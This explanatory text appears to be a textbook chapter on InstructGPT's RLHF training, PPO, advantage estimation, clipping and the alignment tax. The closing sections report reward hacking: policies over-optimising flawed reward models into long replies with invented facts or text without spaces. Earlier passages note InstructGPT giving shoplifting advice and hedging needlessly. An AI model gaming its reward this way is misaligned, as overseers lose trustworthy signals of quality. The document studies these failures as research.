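The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable. This instability was also a problem for PPO's critic, which started as a copy of the reward model. The critic is a second network that predicts the reward still to come from a partly written reply. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Ouyang and colleagues found in early trials that policies trained with the smaller reward model were equally good.

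### Reward, penalty and pretraining text

In the last step, the policy receives a customer's prompt, writes a reply and gets one score. Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first average runs over customers' prompts x and the policy's replies y. The score r(x, y) pulls the policy towards replies that labellers would like. The term with β is the KL penalty, measured here from the SFT model to guard against over-optimisation. The researchers set β to 0.02, so one extra point of reward offsets 50 nats of divergence. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

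The second average runs over passages z from GPT-3's own pretraining data and rewards the policy for still predicting them well. This is the pretraining objective again, with a weight γ of 27.8. For every reply the policy wrote, the software also drew eight pretraining passages, roughly two million in all, which doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to it. They also trained models with γ set to zero, here called plain PPO, and comparing the two shows the effect of the extra term.

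### Preferred to a model a hundred times larger

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with a few examples of instructions being followed well. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, then used the reward model to choose among their candidates. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's replies 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the chosen opening. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

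The test prompts somewhat favoured InstructGPT because they came from people who were already using an early version of it and phrased their requests as instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. They also hired a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, so it is unlikely that the policy had only learned the original labellers' quirks.

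The improvement took little computation compared with pretraining. Researchers measure training in petaflop/s-days, and one is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At the largest size, SFT took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60, about twelve times as much as SFT but less than 2% of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for requests like these customers', money spent on fine-tuning an existing model brought more improvement than money spent on a bigger one.

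### What PPO added to SFT

The 85% figure reflects all the training after pretraining. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. SFT had already produced much of the improvement, since the SFT model's replies ranked above those of GPT-3 with a good prompt.

The results of SFT depend heavily on the demonstrations. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tests into instructions. The resulting models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Public tests consist largely of classification and questions with short answers, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made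 up 57%.

The same point complicates the 73%. Labellers had written 89% of the SFT prompts, and half of the demonstrations for those prompts were at most 18 tokens long. Many of the prompts also reused an instruction with different examples. PPO training used 31,000 real requests from customers, and most of the reward model's data came from such requests too. The test also used customers' requests, so some of PPO's advantage may come from more relevant training data, though it is hard to say how much. As in 2020, nobody trained an SFT model on demonstrations that had taken as much labelling time as the reward model's data.

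On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only what is in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because this comparison is only with GPT-3, it doesn't show whether SFT or PPO led to the improvement.

Results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common myths, help separate the effect of rewards from that of imitation. Automatic graders marked 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, 27% of the SFT model's, 75% of plain PPO's and 69% of InstructGPT's. About half of the SFT model's answers were true, but many of those were true only because they were noncommittal. The size of PPO's gain is doubtful, however. Two of the benchmark's creators told the researchers that the automatic graders overstated it, and human graders found significant but small improvements over GPT-3.

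PPO mostly made the model follow instructions about toxicity more closely. When the researchers told the models to continue a sentence respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the difference disappeared. When the instruction asked for the most biased and offensive text possible, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the SFT model. Human raters found the SFT model the least toxic overall but liked its continuations least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

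InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. One test compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ in a single respect, such as whether the mechanic who finished the repair is "he" or "she". An unbiased model would give both sentences equal probability, for an entropy of 1 bit. InstructGPT scored 0.74, the same as GPT-3, and an instruction to be respectful lowered its score to 0.70 while raising GPT-3's to 0.80. InstructGPT may simply have become more confident in all its outputs, whether or not they are stereotyped.

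### The alignment tax

Training a model to do what people want can make it worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They wanted it to be low, partly because a high tax would give people a reason to use models without the training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before such training minus its score afterwards.

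Plain PPO substantially lowered performance on standard tests. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores, out of 100, on four of them. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a paragraph, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible continuation of a scene. The researchers ran every test with and without worked examples in the prompt.

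| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
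| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

A model can score lower on a benchmark without losing the ability it tests. Without examples, the SFT model's DROP score was little more than half of GPT-3's, but with four worked passages in the prompt it matched GPT-3. It evidently could still do the task but needed examples to show what kind of answer the test required. Examples helped plain PPO too, but it remained 7 points behind GPT-3 on DROP and 18 behind on SQuAD.

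The pretraining term reversed most of the losses. It fully restored SQuAD scores when the prompt contained examples, raised HellaSwag scores above GPT-3's, and recovered about three-quarters of the loss in translation. It did little for DROP without examples. It barely changed labellers' preferences and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. But pretraining text contains plenty that developers don't want a model to write, and training on it may make the model more likely to write some of it.

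The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, which likewise keeps the policy close to an earlier model. They tested it at 1.3 billion parameters, with GPT-3 itself as the reference, and raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover.

The likely reason is where each term measures the change. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on customers' prompts, and hardly any of those resemble a French sentence to translate or a DROP paragraph. The policy can stay close to its reference on the prompts that count and drift elsewhere. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that makes this precise. The change in average reward on an old task is at most

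(range of the reward) · √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence between the old and new policies on replies to the old task's prompts. If that divergence is 0.02 nats, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. A small divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar.

Training on old text directly reinforces the behaviour the model might otherwise forget. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, even though the model could represent both. If a fraction of the training data is old, the best solution gives the old behaviour exactly that share. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx has the same form as the SFT objective, so the argument plausibly applies to PPO-ptx too.

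### Forgetting under SFT and under reinforcement learning

Plain PPO scores below SFT in seven of the table's eight rows, which suggests that reinforcement learning does more damage than imitation. Most experiments since 2025 have found the reverse.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, some with SFT and others with GRPO, a relative of PPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The researchers varied the settings across dozens of runs to compare models with equal skill at the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. Reaching the same skill with SFT caused substantial losses in those scores, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

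Their explanation is that a task usually has many solutions and the two methods reach different ones. In the earlier blue-sky example, suppose a checker accepts both true replies, B and C. The smallest change that makes every reply correct is to drop reply A and keep the ratio of B to C the same, which moves the model 1.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient training ends at this nearest solution. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations. If they all consist of reply C, the model moves 2.3 nats and loses reply B, but its replies are no more correct than after the smaller change.

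If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on well-chosen demonstrations should cause little of it, and a test with images of handwritten digits supported this. A small network had to identify each digit as odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to answer, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Across all the training methods in this toy task, divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

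Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic game by SFT, using answers from a larger Llama model, its score on the game rose by 26 points and its average on other tests fell by 36. With GRPO, its score on the game rose by 60 and it did no worse on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty can't be the main reason. They credit the data instead, because reinforcement learning trains on replies the policy has just written. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained only on the correct ones. Answers the model wrote only once, before training, did not reduce forgetting enough.

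The importance of fresh samples is better established than the link with divergence. Chen and colleagues report that the link didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model that kept more of its old skills under reinforcement learning than under SFT even though its outputs had diverged further.

InstructGPT's losses are compatible with these results, for two plausible reasons. First, labellers liked the PPO models much better than the SFT model, so the models were not equally skilled, and PPO had probably moved further. Second, when a program checks answers, the reward stops rising once the answers are right, whereas a reward model can nearly always score some other wording a little higher, so the policy keeps moving.

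Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, provide some support for the second reason. They repeatedly fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on whichever of its own replies a reward model scored highest. The training data was therefore fresh, but the model still got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as the reward rose. Its answers to common-sense questions improved at first, then got worse too.

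Forgetting also accumulates when a model learns one task after another. Luo and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. With GRPO, its average accuracy fell from 59%, measured just after it learned each task, to 48% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 63% to 40%. Adding a KL penalty measured on the current task made the models learn new tasks less well and, across three model sizes, did not consistently improve how much they retained. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues saw when they raised β.

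SFT does not always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one Qwen3 model did better on a hard science test after SFT than the models trained by reinforcement learning did. Its demonstrations came from a larger Qwen3 model, so they resembled what it might have written anyway. Demonstrations from the same source caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model.

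Training on old data, known as replay, remains a strong remedy for forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that it works better when the model writes new answers to the old prompts. Lin and colleagues, however, got better results than replay on two of three tests without any old data, by averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. Their replay sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, which may be too little to preserve everything a model learned from it.

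### Whose preferences, and which mistakes

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed several possibilities, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. They suspect that labellers came to favour hedged replies in general, and that the reward model learned this preference.

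InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge them. The researchers thought labellers could greatly reduce both faults by searching for prompts the model handled badly and adding them to the training data.

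The researchers considered InstructGPT's obedience to harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave practical advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. It did so because the labellers who produced its training data were told to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, labellers were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so they judged InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used to train it. The researchers left refusals for later work, partly because what counts as harmful depends on the setting and partly because a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too.

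This standard came from a particular group of labellers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Usually only one labeller judged each set of replies, so disagreements seldom appeared in the data. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues point out that training towards the average preference may be wrong where labellers disagree; when a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, that group's preferences might deserve more weight.

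Researchers and customers shaped the reward along with the labellers. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which requests the model practised on, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. The researchers' example is a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

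## PPO step by step

OpenAI trained its summarisers and InstructGPT against their reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy chooses a movement or a button press at each step. When the policy is a language model, it chooses a token at each step.

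PPO builds on the policy gradient, which makes a reply more or less probable according to its advantage. It changes three properties of the plain method, which requires fresh replies for every update, doesn't limit how far an update can move the policy, and treats all the tokens in a reply alike.

### One round of training

In InstructGPT, a round of PPO went as follows:

1. The policy writes replies to 512 prompts, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
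2. The reward model gives each finished reply one score.
3. The software charges the KL penalty at every token, by comparing the policy's probability for that token with the reference model's.
4. The critic predicts, at each point in each reply, how much reward is still to come.
5. From the rewards and the predictions, the software computes an advantage for every token.
6. It splits the replies at random into eight groups of 64, and updates the policy and the critic once on each group.
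7. It discards the replies, and the updated policy writes new ones.

Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 replies over 500 rounds and 4,000 updates. Each prompt appeared about eight times. The summarisation projects trained on each batch of replies four times before discarding it.

The process involves four networks:

| Network | Job | Starts as | Changes during PPO? | Parameters in the largest InstructGPT |
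|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes replies | SFT model | Yes | 175 billion |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | SFT model | No | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores finished replies | Reward model trained on rankings | No | 6 billion |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Copy of the reward model | Yes | 6 billion |

At two bytes per parameter, these weights take up about 724 gigabytes. The two networks being trained need additional memory for higher-precision copies of their weights and for the optimiser's running averages.

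The critic and the reward model both read text and output a number. The reward model scores a finished reply, while the critic estimates how promising a partial answer is if the policy continues it, as *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes it. Suppose a summary so far reads "The trial starts on", and the policy is equally likely to write "Tuesday" or "Thursday" next. If "Tuesday" is correct and scores 1, and "Thursday" scores 0, the critic should predict 0.5. Once the policy has learned to write "Tuesday" nine times out of ten, the correct prediction for the same words is 0.9. This is why the critic keeps training alongside the policy, while the reward model can stay fixed.

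### A reward for every token

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end of a reply, because training used only the output at that position. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarisation system with open models and examined the outputs at earlier positions. In one summary the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the marker that ends the text, and outputs before that marker were almost always negative. A summary without an end marker therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that the original code gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which would also have taught the policy to finish in time.

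The KL penalty, by contrast, applies at every token. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β · log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where y_<t is the reply before that token. The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

Suppose a reply has three tokens and a score of 1.0, and beta is 0.1. If the log ratios are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the policy makes the first token 1.22 times as probable as the reference model does, the second 0.90 times and the third 1.65 times. The token rewards are then −0.02, 0.01 and 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it less probability than the reference model does. The log ratio for a single token can be negative, even though the KL divergence, which is an average of these log ratios, never is.

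The rewards add up to 0.94, the same total as subtracting the whole penalty from the final score. Applying the penalty token by token links each part of it to the token that incurred it, but the score is harder to divide among the tokens.

### The credit assignment problem

We can't tell from a score of 1.0 which of the three tokens produced it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest policy gradient avoids it by giving every token the same weight. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that this kind of estimate gets noisier as the number of steps grows, because the effect of each action is mixed with the effects of all the others. If a 100-token summary has one mistake, "Thursday" for "Tuesday", its low score makes all 100 tokens less probable, including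 the 99 that were fine. The errors cancel out because the good tokens also appear in good summaries, but this takes many samples.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method they propose, uses the critic to reduce the noise. Let V_t be the critic's prediction just before token t. Once the policy has written the token, the reward for it is known and the critic makes a new prediction. The difference from the old prediction is

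δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

No reward remains after the last token, so the next prediction counts as zero. If the critic is accurate, δ_t equals the token's true advantage on average. It contains little noise because it covers only one step, but any error in the critic affects it directly.

A two-step estimate adds the next difference:

δ_t + δ_{t+1} = r_t + r_{t+1} + V_{t+2} − V_t

The prediction in the middle, V_{t+1}, has cancelled out. Each further step replaces a prediction with rewards that the reply actually received, so the estimate depends less on the critic and picks up more noise. GAE averages the estimates of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor lambda (λ) at each step:

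A_t = (1 − λ) · [ δ_t + λ(δ_t + δ_{t+1}) + λ²(δ_t + δ_{t+1} + δ_{t+2}) + … ]

Here δ_t appears in every estimate, and the weights of all the estimates sum to 1. The next difference, δ_{t+1}, is missing only from the shortest estimate, so its weights sum to λ. The one after that gets λ², and so on, which leaves

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

The software computes this backwards from the end of the reply, using A_t = δ_t + λ·A_{t+1}. The general formula also has a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. The OpenAI projects set it to 1, which removes this effect.

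Suppose the critic predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 before the three tokens of the example, and λ is 0.95, the value Stiennon and colleagues used:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Critic's prediction after the token | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Difference δ | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
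| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The third token's advantage is 0.25. The second's is 0.21 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.45, and the first's is 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.45, or about 0.51. All three are positive because the reply's total reward was 0.94 and the critic had predicted 0.4. Adding each advantage to the old prediction gives the critic's new targets, about 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95. Training moves the critic's predictions towards these targets by reducing the squared error, so a similar reply will get smaller advantages next time.

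Most implementations then subtract the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues describe. If the average were 0.4, the third token's advantage would become negative, and PPO would make that token less probable even though it turned out better than the critic had predicted.

### What lambda trades away

Errors in the critic bias the update when λ is below 1, but not when λ is 1, because the critic's prediction then serves only as a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because extra samples average noise away but a biased algorithm can still converge to a poor solution. They nevertheless recommend a value between 0 and 1, since a moderately accurate critic removes much of the noise while adding only a little bias.

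The false summary shows how much the advantages depend on the critic. Suppose the critic predicts 1.0 until the word "Thursday" and 0.2 after it, and the final score is 0.2. Ignoring the KL penalty, the only nonzero difference is the −0.8 at "Thursday". The advantage is −0.8 for that token, −0.76 for the token before it and −0.48 for the token ten places earlier. Tokens after it get zero. This is far from perfect, because earlier tokens are penalized too, but the mistake gets the largest penalty.

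If the critic instead predicts the same score for a true date and a false one, its prediction stays at 1.0 until the score arrives, and the −0.8 falls on the last token of the summary. A "Thursday" 30 tokens earlier gets an advantage of only −0.17, and every correct token after it gets a larger penalty than the mistake does. GAE assigns credit well only to the extent that the critic's predictions already reflect what makes a reply good or bad.

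The critic matters even more in long replies. With λ at 0.95, a difference at the end of a 48-token summary counts toward the first token's advantage at 9% of its full weight. In a 200-token reply, that falls to less than 0.01%, so the advantages of the opening tokens come almost entirely from the critic's predictions.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that trying to fix this by rewarding each token can make the problem worse. People judge claims and sentences, and a single token often has no quality of its own. If the score is noisy, dividing it finely can amplify the noise. Their method rewords each sentence to see how the score changes, uses those changes to divide the score among the sentences, and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. They report steadier training than with existing ways of assigning credit, which fits their argument, though the method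 adds many calls to the reward model.

### Why the critic starts from the reward model

If the critic started with random weights, the policy's first updates would be based on meaningless advantages. The reward model is a convenient starting point for the critic because it already turns text into a number on the right scale. Huang and colleagues say that starting the critic this way can greatly improve the policy's first updates and reduce how far the policy drifts.

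The copy is still a poor critic at first. The reward model's outputs in the middle of a reply are mostly low, as in the summary that began at −4.87, so a fresh copy underestimates the reward to come. Early tokens then get advantages that are too high, whatever their quality. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) argues that this bias pushes models that should reason at length before answering towards short replies, and *VAPO* (2025) describes the same failure. Both papers train the critic alone on replies from a fixed policy before PPO begins. The problem is probably milder in summaries of 48 tokens, where the final score can still affect the advantages of the first tokens.

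*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* goes further and trains a critic on the human comparisons, with no separate reward model. Its argument is similar to the one for DPO, that PPO collects no new human judgments. The method then freezes the critic, which avoids training a second network, but a frozen critic can't adjust to changes in the policy, such as the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the trial example.

The critic also has its own weights. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had used one network as both policy and critic, with one output for the next token and another for the predicted reward. In that design, training the critic also changes the layers that produce the text. The critic's errors are large early in training, and Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting them could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. When they compared the two designs in 2020, separate networks reached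 clearly higher reward. Some of that gain may come from the starting point, since only a separate critic can begin as a copy of the reward model. A separate critic requires memory for another network.

### Using old replies: the probability ratio

Writing replies is slow because the policy produces them one token at a time, whereas an update can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once. Making several updates from each batch of replies therefore saves time. But after the first update, the policy in training differs from π_old, the earlier version that wrote the replies.

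A standard statistical correction, importance sampling, deals with this. For any given beginning of a reply, the average advantage of the next token under the new policy is

Σ π(y_t) · A_t = Σ π_old(y_t) · [ π(y_t) / π_old(y_t) ] · A_t

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's tokens, which the software already has, with each advantage multiplied by the probability ratio

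ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The new policy would sample that token 1.5 times as often, so each occurrence in the old policy's samples is weighted by 1.5.

At the start of a round, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The gradient of ρ_t · A_t is then the ordinary policy gradient, so with only one update per round, PPO would make the same update as an ordinary policy gradient method. InstructGPT used each reply for only one update, but by the time it used the last group of 64 replies, updates on the other seven groups had already changed the policy, so the ratios could differ from 1.

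The probabilities in the ratios also have to be reproducible. Many networks train with dropout, which randomly switches off some units to prevent overfitting. Huang and colleagues turn it off during PPO, because with dropout the same policy would give the same token a slightly different probability each time, and the ratio would differ from 1 before any update.

### Clipping steps that are too large

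The correction works only while the new policy stays close to the old one. It accounts for the changed probability of each token, but not for changes in how often the policy would write the text before it. The advantages are also out of date, because they reflect how the old policy continued from each point. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated policy-gradient steps on the same samples often change the policy so much that its performance collapses.

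An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, put a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. According to Shen and colleagues, enforcing it takes calculations that are expensive for large networks. PPO gets a similar effect by changing the objective for each token to

min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the range and moves it to the nearest limit outside. InstructGPT used an epsilon (ε) of 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows what happens to a token whose advantage is 0.45 or −0.45 once its ratio has left the range:

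| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.675 | 0.54 | 0.54 (clipped) | None |
| −0.45 | 1.5 | −0.675 | −0.54 | −0.675 (unclipped) | Lowers the probability |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.36 | 0.225 (unclipped) | Raises the probability |
| −0.45 | 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.36 | −0.36 (clipped) | None |

The clipped term doesn't change when the ratio changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. A good token that is already 1.5 times as probable as before gets no further push. A bad token with the same ratio has moved in the wrong direction, and the update still pushes it back down. PPO takes the minimum because, with the clipped term alone, the bad token's gradient would also be zero and its own objective wouldn't correct the mistake.

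Clipping removes the incentive to go beyond the limits, but it doesn't stop the policy from doing so. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates that favour other tokens can still raise a token's ratio to, say, 1.5. The limits on a token's probability are proportional to its old value. If a token starts at 0.01, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08.

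Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With an epsilon of 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, mostly because training on one task, a running "half-cheetah", left the robot far worse than random movement. The experiment used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, so it is weak evidence about the best setting for a language model. Ouyang and colleagues still used the same epsilon.

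### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain changes to the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, the version that generated the current batch. After each round, the updated policy becomes the new π_old, so the probability ratio between the two returns to 1. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays the same throughout training.

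Clipping therefore can't prevent a slow drift. If a token's probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds, no ratio passes the limit, but the token ends up about 6.2 times as probable as at the start. The KL penalty grows each round. With beta at 0.1, the penalty each time the policy writes the token rises from zero to about 0.18 over the ten rounds. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, one policy drifted 250 nats from the supervised model despite clipping.

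The KL penalty cannot replace clipping. Shen and colleagues point out that implementations calculate the token rewards, including the penalty, when the policy generates the replies, and keep them fixed during the updates that follow. If an update moves the policy much too far, the penalty reflects this only in the next batch, when the damaged policy is already generating the replies.

The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping. That penalty was based on the divergence from π_old, so it limited each update, as clipping does. Its best average score in the robot tests was 0.74, and later language-model projects kept clipping.

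## Why PPO training breaks down, and what has been tried

PPO worked for OpenAI, but other groups struggled to repeat its results. Their training runs failed in two ways, both of which people call collapse. In one, the reward keeps rising while the replies get worse, because the model over-optimises a faulty reward. In the other, the reward falls, often suddenly, because the training process has gone wrong.

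### Healthy curves, worse replies

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, documented the first kind of failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO. The loss settled smoothly and the reward climbed, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring replies to be better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model scored very highly.

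The problem did show up in three other measurements: the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model changed sharply, its replies grew longer, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so the low value means the policy was very confident in its stock replies.

The reward model was a likely cause of the length. In the Chinese examples where its scores differed most from people's preferences, it had given the longer reply a higher score, and that reply often contained invented facts. For example, it scored a biography of the gymnast Zou Kai that gave the wrong birthplace and birth year well above a shorter, correct one. Accuracy on a test set was also not enough to identify a good reward model. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results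 when it started from the 200-step version.

Zheng and colleagues then tried the usual remedies one at a time. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made little difference. Standardising them and cutting off extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the same drift appeared in longer runs. Only two constraints gave lasting stability, the KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The bonus was very sensitive to its settings, so they recommended the KL penalty.

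Their final recipe, PPO-max, combined the KL penalty with standardised rewards, pretraining text and a critic trained before the policy. It ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred its replies 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5%, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The team aimed for stability rather than the best final quality, and they note that stability doesn't guarantee quality.

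### Details missing from the published recipe

Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details that they worked out while rebuilding OpenAI's 2020 summariser. Besides turning off dropout, three of them show how much the effects vary:

- **The filler token.** Training software pads short texts with filler tokens and leaves the filler out of the loss. Many programs use the end-of-text marker as filler, so the loss also ignores the real end of each summary and the model may never learn to stop. With a separate filler token, the models learned to end their summaries.
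- **Reward whitening.** This optional step divides each batch's rewards by their standard deviation. It made summaries shorter, and they won fewer comparisons. Among summaries of similar length, it made little difference.
- **The side on which the filler goes.** Moving the filler from the right of the text to the left changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005, which is negligible.

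The rebuilt system reproduced OpenAI's finding that the method reliably improves larger models. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above the posters' own nearly 80% of the time.

The smallest models were less reliable. Huang and colleagues trained each size with four random seeds, and two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. Both earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The reward model is a more likely cause than PPO, which did increase the reward it was trained to maximize. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones.

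### Failures of the critic

When the reward itself falls, the critic is one possible cause. Failures caused by the critic are specific to PPO and other methods that use one, and removing the critic eliminates them.

A critic can start with poor value estimates, as the section on PPO described. Zheng and colleagues found that training the critic before the policy made early updates steadier. Initializing the critic from the SFT model instead of the reward model made little difference in the end. This suggests that the starting point matters less than Huang and colleagues thought, provided the critic has time to learn.

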